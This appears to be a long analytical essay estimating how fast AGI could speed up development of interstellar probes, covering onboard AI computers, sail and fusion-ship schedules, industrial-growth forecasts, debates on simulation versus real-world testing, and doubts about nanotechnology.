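Radio signals can take 44 minutes to travel to Mars and back, so rovers already steer around rocks without waiting for instructions from Earth. In 2022 NASA's DART probe guided itself for the last four hours before it hit an asteroid. A lander has to process large amounts of sensor data before it touches down, so JPL is now testing the HPSC processor with data from real landings, according to Mobility Engineering's *NASA Starts Testing Microchip’s Next Generation Space Processor*.

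Most spacecraft respond to unexpected faults by entering safe mode, in which they switch off everything inessential, point an antenna at Earth and wait for instructions. In November 2023 a failed memory chip made Voyager 1's data unreadable. Engineers sent a command, worked out the fault from the reply and moved the affected software to other parts of the memory, and they had usable data again after five months. At Proxima Centauri, two such round-trip exchanges with Earth would take 17 years.

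AGI on board could do the engineers' part of that work, because by definition it could diagnose unfamiliar faults, rewrite software and change the mission plan as well as human experts. Developers would not need a separate research programme to automate each of these skills. They would still have to show that the AI works reliably on damaged hardware and keeps doing what they intended when nobody can correct it.

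Ordinary testing isn't enough for autonomous systems because it can miss rare faults. In May 1999, a program called Remote Agent took control of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. It soon froze because two of its processes were each waiting for the other. The fault depended on such unlikely timing that it had never appeared in ground tests. Before the flight, researchers had found a very similar fault in another part of the program using a model checker, software that explores every possible order of events.

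Mathematical proof can go further. Researchers have proved that seL4, a small operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, does exactly what its specification requires. The project took roughly 20 person-years of work, which many AIs could do quickly. But the proof holds only if the hardware works correctly, and a cosmic ray can make it malfunction. The proof also requires an exact specification, which nobody can write for a broad instruction such as "respond sensibly to surprises".

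Engineers can test such judgement in simulated missions. At 1,000 times normal speed, a 42-year voyage takes 15 days, and thousands of simulations can run at once, each with different faults. This makes the software much faster to test than any engine. The simulations would still leave out faults that neither the engineers nor their AI had imagined.

### Hein's AI probe

An AI this capable needs a large computer, which changes the design of the whole craft. Hein (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization*, assumes that it needs 10²⁰ operations a second, one estimate of the human brain's computing power. He also assumes that computers become 100,000 times as powerful per kilogram by 2050:

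1. At 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per kilogram, the computer weighs 40 tonnes.
2. It draws about 100 megawatts, so solar cells that supply a kilowatt per kilogram weigh 100 tonnes.
3. Nearly all that power turns into heat. Radiators that shed a kilowatt per kilogram weigh another 100 tonnes.
4. Other equipment weighs half as much as the computer, or 20 tonnes, which brings the total to 260 tonnes.

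Power and cooling therefore make up more than three quarters of the mass. Halving power consumption would save 100 tonnes, while halving the mass of the computer and other equipment would save only 30.

Hein's estimate may already be too high. Reaching 10²⁰ operations a second would take about 28 Kyber Galaxy systems. If each weighs half a tonne and draws 200 kilowatts, the total mass under Hein's other assumptions is about 32 tonnes. The comparison favours the new hardware because Hein started from a supercomputer that does more precise arithmetic. However, AI models often need much less precision.

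Hein's probe would have no sunlight for power during the cruise, so it would switch its AI off and then switch it on close to the target star. Proxima Centauri is about 1/600 as bright as the Sun, so a probe would have to orbit within about 6 million kilometres of the star to get as much light as the Earth does. That would put the computer close to the star's flares. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018), which Hein wrote with Stephen Baxter, lists radiation protection for the AI among the neglected problems.

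A craft with a fusion reactor could run its AI slowly. On 1 megawatt instead of 100, a problem that takes a day at full speed would take 100 days, which is still far less than the wait for a reply from Earth.

Hein also expects the computer to need constant repair, with robots replacing failed modules from a store of spares. If the computer has 1,000 modules and 2% fail each year, running it throughout a 42-year voyage would use about 840 spares, almost enough for a second computer. The spares have to come from Earth unless the ship carries a factory that can make chips.

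### Estimates for the computer

Each round produces a complete computer with its control software. NASA chose Microchip to develop HPSC in August 2022, and JPL began testing it three and a half years later. A round without AGI might therefore take 2 years to design, 1 to build and half a year to test (with a range of 0.3 to 1), including the 116-day dose test. The final unattended run in deep space takes 2 years (1 to 5). AI makes design 100 times as fast, as in the other estimates. With three rounds and construction twice as fast, Case 1 takes

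3 × (2/100 + 1/2 + 0.5) + 2 = 5.1 years

Without any speed-up, the same programme would take 12.5 years.

| Case | Rounds | Speed-up in construction | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (2–5) | 2 (1–3) | 5 years | 2–15 years |
| 2 | 2 (1–4) | 5 (3–10) | 3 years | 1–10 years |
| 3 | 1 (1–3) | 5 (3–10) | 3 years | 1–9 years |

Case 1 starts without robots that could do repairs, so it covers a computer that can switch to spare modules electronically. The Case 1 estimate would rise to about seven years if every round had to wait nine months for a beam. It would rise to 13 years if the chips had to pass a slow test to 1,000 krad, so designers would do better to move the computer away from the reactor or add shielding.

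On these estimates, the computer matures fastest of the four technologies. In Case 1 it takes less than half as long as the laser-driven sail, but in Cases 2 and 3 it finishes only about a year earlier. It benefits from a large commercial chip industry, and its parts are small enough to test in great numbers. A sail weighing a few grams would instead need a tiny, almost unshielded chip that can aim a camera and a transmitter.

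The estimates depend on accepting a two-year test as enough. Voyager 1's computers, launched in 1977, have lasted 49 years in space, but their transistors are more than a hundred times as wide as modern ones and may wear out differently. Heating can speed up some kinds of ageing, and beams can deliver decades' worth of particle strikes in a short time, but no short test reproduces decades of slow radiation and ageing acting together. After two years, engineers could reasonably claim to know of nothing that would stop the computer within 42 years, but not to have shown that it will last that long. They would have even less evidence for a 1,000-year voyage to a more distant star.

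A twin computer in deep space near the Sun could give the ship some warning of age-related faults. If the twin is two years older, it will reveal each fault two years before the ship's computer reaches the same age. But the warning has to catch up with a ship moving at a tenth of light speed, and after about 20 years of flight it would arrive too late. To cover the whole voyage to Proxima Centauri, the twin would need a head start of at least 4.2 years.

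## Combining the four schedules and checking them against published forecasts

No mission needs all the hardware estimated so far, and engineers can develop much of it at the same time. Adding up every estimate would therefore give far too late a date. When branches of a project don't depend on one another, only the slowest one matters:

mission time = slowest branch + integration + full-system flight test

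Integration means joining the finished parts into one craft. Steps within a branch, such as developing the fusion device and then its rocket, happen in sequence, so their times still add.

### A sail and a fusion ship

The sail mission sends a probe weighing a few grams past Proxima Centauri at a fifth of light speed. It has two branches, the sail with its lasers and the computer. Suppose that fitting the chip, camera and transmitter to the sail would ordinarily take 1 year to design and 1 to build, and that the test flight takes 1 year (six months to 2 years). With the speed-ups used throughout, Case 1 takes

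11.1 + (1/100 + 1/2) + 1 = 12.6 years

The computer is ready six years before the sail in this case, so developing it faster would not bring the launch forward.

The fusion mission carries a self-replicating factory and stops at its destination. Its branches are the fusion device followed by the rocket, the factory on Earth followed by the lunar one, and the computer. The complete ship would ordinarily take 2 years to design and 4 to build. On a test flight of 2 years (1 to 5), it accelerates, shuts down, restarts, brakes and lands its factory on an asteroid. Case 1 takes

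32.7 + (2/100 + 4/2) + 2 = 36.7 years

| Mission | Case | Branches, years | Integration and flight, years | Total, years | Range, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sail | 1 | Sail 11, computer 5 | 1.5 | 13 | 7–31 |
| Sail | 2 | Sail 4, computer 3 | 1.2 | 6 | 2–14 |
| Sail | 3 | Sail 4, computer 3 | 1.2 | 5 | 2–12 |
| Fusion ship | 1 | Rocket 30, factory 33, computer 5 | 4.0 | 37 | 14–129 |
| Fusion ship | 2 | Rocket 17, factory 19, computer 3 | 2.8 | 22 | 7–81 |
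| Fusion ship | 3 | Rocket 13, factory 15, computer 3 | 2.8 | 18 | 6–71 |

The totals use unrounded figures. The ranges work as before, and the fusion schedule again starts once a machine like SPARC has reached its planned gain.

Adding up the times of the fusion ship's branches instead of taking the slowest would give 72 years in Case 1, almost twice the right answer. Leaving out the factory would shorten the schedule by only about two and a half years, because the rocket takes nearly as long.

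Without any speed-up from AI, the same formulas give 30 years for the sail and 77 for the fusion ship. AI therefore shortens the sail schedule by a factor of 2.4 to 6.4, depending on the case, and the fusion schedule by a factor of 2.1 to 4.3. Both ranges are well below the tenfold average speed-up needed to fit a century of progress into a decade. Duraisamy considers a tenfold acceleration plausible in pure mathematics, where he guesses that thinking and routine mathematical labour make up about 90% of the bottleneck, but a starship requires far more construction and waiting than a proof does.

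### The chance that everything is ready

Suppose four technologies each have a 70% chance of being ready by a given year. If their chances are independent, the probability that all four are ready is 0.7⁴, or 24%. If they always succeed or fail together, it is 70%. Four independent technologies would each need a 91% chance for the probability that all are ready to reach 70%.

The four schedules are correlated because the same AI would work on all four technologies. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AGI is very good at hardware research, in which case each technology has a 90% chance of being ready in time. If AGI is mediocre at it, each has a 40% chance. Each technology is still 70% likely overall (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4), but the probability of having all four is now 40% (0.6 × 0.9⁴ + 0.4 × 0.4⁴).

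Physical surprises can make the schedules diverge. For example, a reactor wall that sheds dust into the plasma would delay fusion without delaying the sail. Competition for technicians can have an even stronger effect in Case 1, because those who rescue the fusion programme can't work on the factory programme. When one technology's success makes another's failure more likely, the joint probability of success can fall below 24%.

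For the same reason, the estimate of 37 years for the fusion ship in Case 1 is probably too short. Its two slow branches have similar central estimates, and a delay in either delays the mission. If each branch has an 80% chance of taking between half and twice its central estimate, and the two are independent, they have an even chance of both being ready within 42 years, not 33, and the mission takes about 46. The same correction adds about five years in Case 2, four in Case 3 and less than one for the sail. No correction is needed if the delays come entirely from a shared cause, such as weaker AI than expected.

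### Armstrong and Sandberg's route to other galaxies

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a three-part plan by which humanity could send self-replicating probes to every galaxy within reach. Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show that if aliens exist, our failure to see them is even more puzzling than it seems.

Armstrong and Sandberg's probe carries a replicator weighing 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. They base this figure on nature, where the smallest acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into an oak tree. Their upper limit for the replicator is 500 tonnes, based on Freitas's REPRO design. The probe carries a rocket only for braking. A fusion-powered version weighs 15 tonnes and travels at 80% of light speed.

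The launcher uses magnetic coils or lasers that stay behind to accelerate the probes, so the probes need no fuel for the outward journey. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that half the energy reaches the probe. They would send two fusion probes to each of about 760 million galaxies, in case dust destroys one.

Power for the launches comes from a Dyson swarm, a huge number of mirrors and solar collectors orbiting the Sun, which robots build by taking Mercury apart. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. The panels power the launch of material into space, where it is made into more collectors. These send power back to Mercury to launch more material. Each batch takes five years to process. The planet is gone after 31 years, with most of its mass leaving in the last four. The finished swarm collects enough energy in six hours to launch all the fusion probes.

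Armstrong and Sandberg's 31-year schedule covers industrial growth and construction with technology that already works, so it would come after the estimates in the table. Epoch AI nevertheless summarises the argument as showing that humanity could launch such a project "within decades". Armstrong and Sandberg assume only that AI and self-replicators will plausibly be available "over the next few millennia", and they say that estimating when, how and if such machines could be built is far more subtle than showing that physics permits them.

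A trip to Proxima Centauri needs much less. With Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for fusion exhaust, a 30-gram replicator could brake from a tenth of light speed if the whole probe weighed about 100 grams at launch. Benford's cheaper sail could carry roughly that much at that speed. But Armstrong and Sandberg allow only 5% of the rocket's mass for the engine and other hardware, which would leave about 3 grams for a fusion engine.

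The replicator's mass matters even more. With the 500-tonne version, the launch takes 11,400 years of the swarm's output instead of six hours. Armstrong and Sandberg consider dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable parts of their design, but for a first mission to a nearby star, the greatest uncertainty is how many rounds of development it would take to get from a 100-tonne factory to a 30-gram one.

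### How soon test facilities could multiply

A Case 2 schedule starts only once its extra robots and test facilities are ready. *The Industrial Explosion*, by Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought, is the best-known argument that this could happen quickly. They expect AI to direct human workers first, then run fully automated factories, and eventually build with nanotechnology. They estimate that once robots can make more robots, their number would first double in about a year. Part of their evidence is that American manufacturers produce output each year worth about half as much as their factories and equipment, which implies a doubling time of two years. Working day and night under better management could roughly halve that time.

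Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper to make, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings of the robot stock. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of the stock, and the first three take a year each, the stock grows about 500-fold in just over five years. They think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, by analogy with fast-breeding animals.

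Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar starting speed without assuming new technology. He uses US government data on what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work and it reinvested everything it made. Output doubles in about a year, or in well under two years when construction delays are included. Growth starts more slowly because few autonomous robots exist. Electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the second. Binder also argues that a few jobs that only humans can do would not stop the boom, because if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers.

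However, the world's robot stock most recently took six years to double, according to Forethought. Vasco Grilo, who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. A factory that makes a million robots also cannot necessarily make a test facility such as a neutron source, which needs its own design, construction and commissioning. Davidson and Hadshar accept part of this point, since they expect some research to speed up only after industry has grown enough to build the experiments it needs.

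A programme could start under Case 1 and switch to Case 2 when the robots arrive. If they arrive after five years, the fusion mission will have completed about 14% of its Case 1 schedule (5/36.7). The remaining 86% takes 18.6 years at the Case 2 pace, for a total of about 24 years. If the robots take 15 years to arrive, the total rises to about 28 years. A ten-year difference in when the robots arrive therefore changes this estimate by only about four years, because people and AI can make progress in the meantime.

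### Hassabis on reaching the stars

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has given the earliest prominent date for interstellar travel. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that if AGI goes well, humanity should flourish, "travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy", and adding, "I think that will begin to happen in 2030". Wilkins replies in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us “Colonize the Galaxy”* that even a ship launched at light speed within a year would not reach Proxima Centauri by 2030.

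The reply is correct about arrival, but "begin" could also mean a launch or the start of serious development. Even a launch by 2030 would be extremely early. If AGI, robots and test facilities were all in place today, the sail mission in Case 2 would be ready around 2032 on the central estimate.

Hassabis was less specific in a later interview in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026). He hoped for a new golden era of discovery in 10 to 15 years if AI is "done right", with AI helping on fusion, solar power or batteries. People could then use that energy to explore the galaxy. He gave no date for starflight, but putting better energy first resembles the fusion branch above. A fusion ship launched in the 2040s would fit both his account and the shorter estimates for Cases 2 and 3.

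Much of the disagreement between Hassabis and Wilkins is about what counts as starting, but it also reflects an engineering choice about whether to launch an unproven craft. An organisation willing to do so can start years sooner. A gram-sized probe is cheap and carries nobody, so losing most of a batch might be acceptable.

The case for waiting is strongest for the fusion ship. If it fails on arrival after 42 years, the news takes another 4.2 years to reach Earth, so the project loses 46 years to a fault that a two-year test might have revealed.

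### Real-world feedback and simulation

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article in Asterisk, sets out where the *AI 2027* forecasters disagree with the sceptics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The forecasters think AI could transform the world within a decade, possibly even producing nanofactories and Dyson swarms. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change, like that from earlier technologies. A Dyson swarm within a decade is much faster than Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, in which only two batches of material would be finished by then. It would require AI to develop the machines in very few rounds, and the machines to process each batch in far less than five years.

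Narayanan gives his main reason in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra, where he argues that AI has to learn to handle unusual situations by doing real tasks in real organisations, where it can fail and improve. That takes time, and people are reluctant to let it practise where mistakes have serious consequences. He and Kapoor add in their guide to AI as Normal Technology that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They are mostly discussing how AI spreads through society, but the argument applies at least as strongly to developing an engine, whose real operating conditions may exist only inside a full-size prototype.

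Cotra answers that practice on tasks that are easy to repeat could transfer to tasks that are hard to repeat. She suggests that after ten million attempts at various video games, an AI might need only 10,000 examples of real legal or engineering work, instead of ten million. She also thinks current systems are unreliable mainly because they are poor at noticing their own mistakes and at learning from few examples. If they reached human level at both, they might become reliable without years of practice in each job. For hardware, this would mean that an AI trained on thousands of simulated and small machines could get a large one right after very few attempts.

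They disagree mainly about the value of simulation, and Narayanan accepts that evidence could settle the question. He says he would count "truly convincing simulations" against his view, as well as an AI that had learned a real-world skill such as driving mostly in the laboratory. *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* (2025) takes a similar position, describing a "reality gap" between models and the world that larger AI systems alone may not close. Neither position implies a fixed number of test rounds, since a simulator could be good enough to perfect a laser array but fail to predict how a reactor wall decays.

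Narayanan and Kapoor decline to describe the distant future. They argue that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. This is a serious objection to predicting any date for a starship. It applies less to minimum times for known tests, such as a two-year engine burn, though a later discovery might make the test unnecessary.

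### Chemists' doubts about nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology would change the estimates more than any other invention, because assemblers, tiny machines that place atoms precisely, might build both a 30-gram replicator and its chips. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in the 1980s. Assemblers would hold reactive molecules in position to form chosen bonds, and could eventually make more assemblers.

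The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that this could not work in general. A chemical reaction involves many atoms in a very small space, he said, so there is no room for enough mechanical "fingers" to control them all. Atoms would also stick to the fingers instead of moving where they were needed. In a published exchange two years later, Drexler replied that assemblers would not need a finger for every atom, and that ribosomes, the machines in cells that make proteins, already join molecules in a programmed order. Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, which limits what they can make, and that nobody had shown how to get the same control without it.

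The physicist Richard Jones has also argued that miniature gears and bearings may not behave like large ones, because molecules constantly jostle one another at room temperature and surfaces attract each other strongly at that scale. Drexler's designs use very stiff materials such as diamond to reduce these effects. In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such machines would be.

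If an assembler did work, making more would be quick. Armstrong and Sandberg mention a published design weighing about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. About 48 doublings would turn one such machine into a gram of them, which would take seven weeks at one doubling a day. But Armstrong and Sandberg also say that no known engineering pathway leads to such a machine.

Supporters and critics of rapid nanotechnology therefore disagree mostly about how many rounds it will take to build the first assembler. The best argument for a short programme is that AI could calculate the behaviour of small groups of atoms very accurately and reject most bad designs without an experiment. The argument for a long one is that each crude tool has to make the next, slightly better one, and an error in an early tool spoils everything made with it. Nobody has completed such a sequence, so the factory estimates above leave out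 assemblers.

### How much each premise matters

The disputes are about four premises: how many rounds must happen in sequence, how many of them simulation can replace, how soon test facilities become plentiful, and whether anyone would launch an unproven craft. The table shows how changing these premises affects the fusion ship's schedule, starting from the 22 years in Case 2. The last row leaves out the long endurance tests, the extra generations of factories and the full-system flight.

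| Assumption | Time for the fusion ship |
|---|---|
| Case 2, central estimate | 22 years |
| Twice as many test rounds | 31 years |
| Simulation replaces half the rounds | 17 years |
| Today's laboratories and technicians (Case 1) | 37 years |
| Launch without the long final tests | 12 years |

Simulation saves only five years because the final tests still have to be run, while skipping those tests saves ten. In Case 3, skipping them cuts the estimate from 18 years to 7, so the amount of proof required affects the estimate most when the AI is most capable.

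The same change makes Cotra's "year or two" possible, but only for a sail. With the most favourable inputs in Case 2 or 3 and no final flights before the real launch, the formulas give about 1.4 years. A craft developed on that schedule would not be mature under the definition used here.

### Observations that should change the estimates

Some useful tests of AI's research ability can be run without a spacecraft. In his AI newsletter, Clark describes a benchmark in which an AI agent has to work out how an unknown material conducts and stores heat. The agent gets the results of one heating experiment, can design four more, and has a simulator whose physics may be wrong, though the agent gets no warning when it is. It has to give ranges that should contain the true values 95% of the time. Agents that notice when the simulator is wrong and give accurate ranges would be much safer to trust with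 a reactor design.

| Observation | Change to the estimates |
|---|---|
| AI learns a difficult physical skill almost entirely in simulation and then performs it reliably | Fewer rounds, so shorter |
| AI agents reliably detect when a simulator is wrong | Fewer rounds, so shorter |
| Large machines designed by AGI need as many rebuilds as earlier ones did | More rounds, so longer |
| The world's robot stock starts doubling in under two years | Earlier switch to Case 2 |
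| Electricity generation has barely sped up four years after AGI | Later switch to Case 2 |
| A workshop copies all its own machine tools, including the motors | Shorter for factories |
| A nanoscale tool builds a second, equally accurate tool | Much shorter for factories, and perhaps for everything else |
| Space agencies accept accelerated tests in place of full-length ones | Earlier launches, with a higher risk of failure |

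The cause of a delay determines how many estimates should change. If a glue in the sail turns brittle, only the sail estimate should rise. If AI-designed lasers, reactors and factories all need twice as many rebuilds as planned, the AI is probably worse at hardware than every estimate assumed, so forecasters should lengthen all the schedules, including those for programmes that have not yet had problems.
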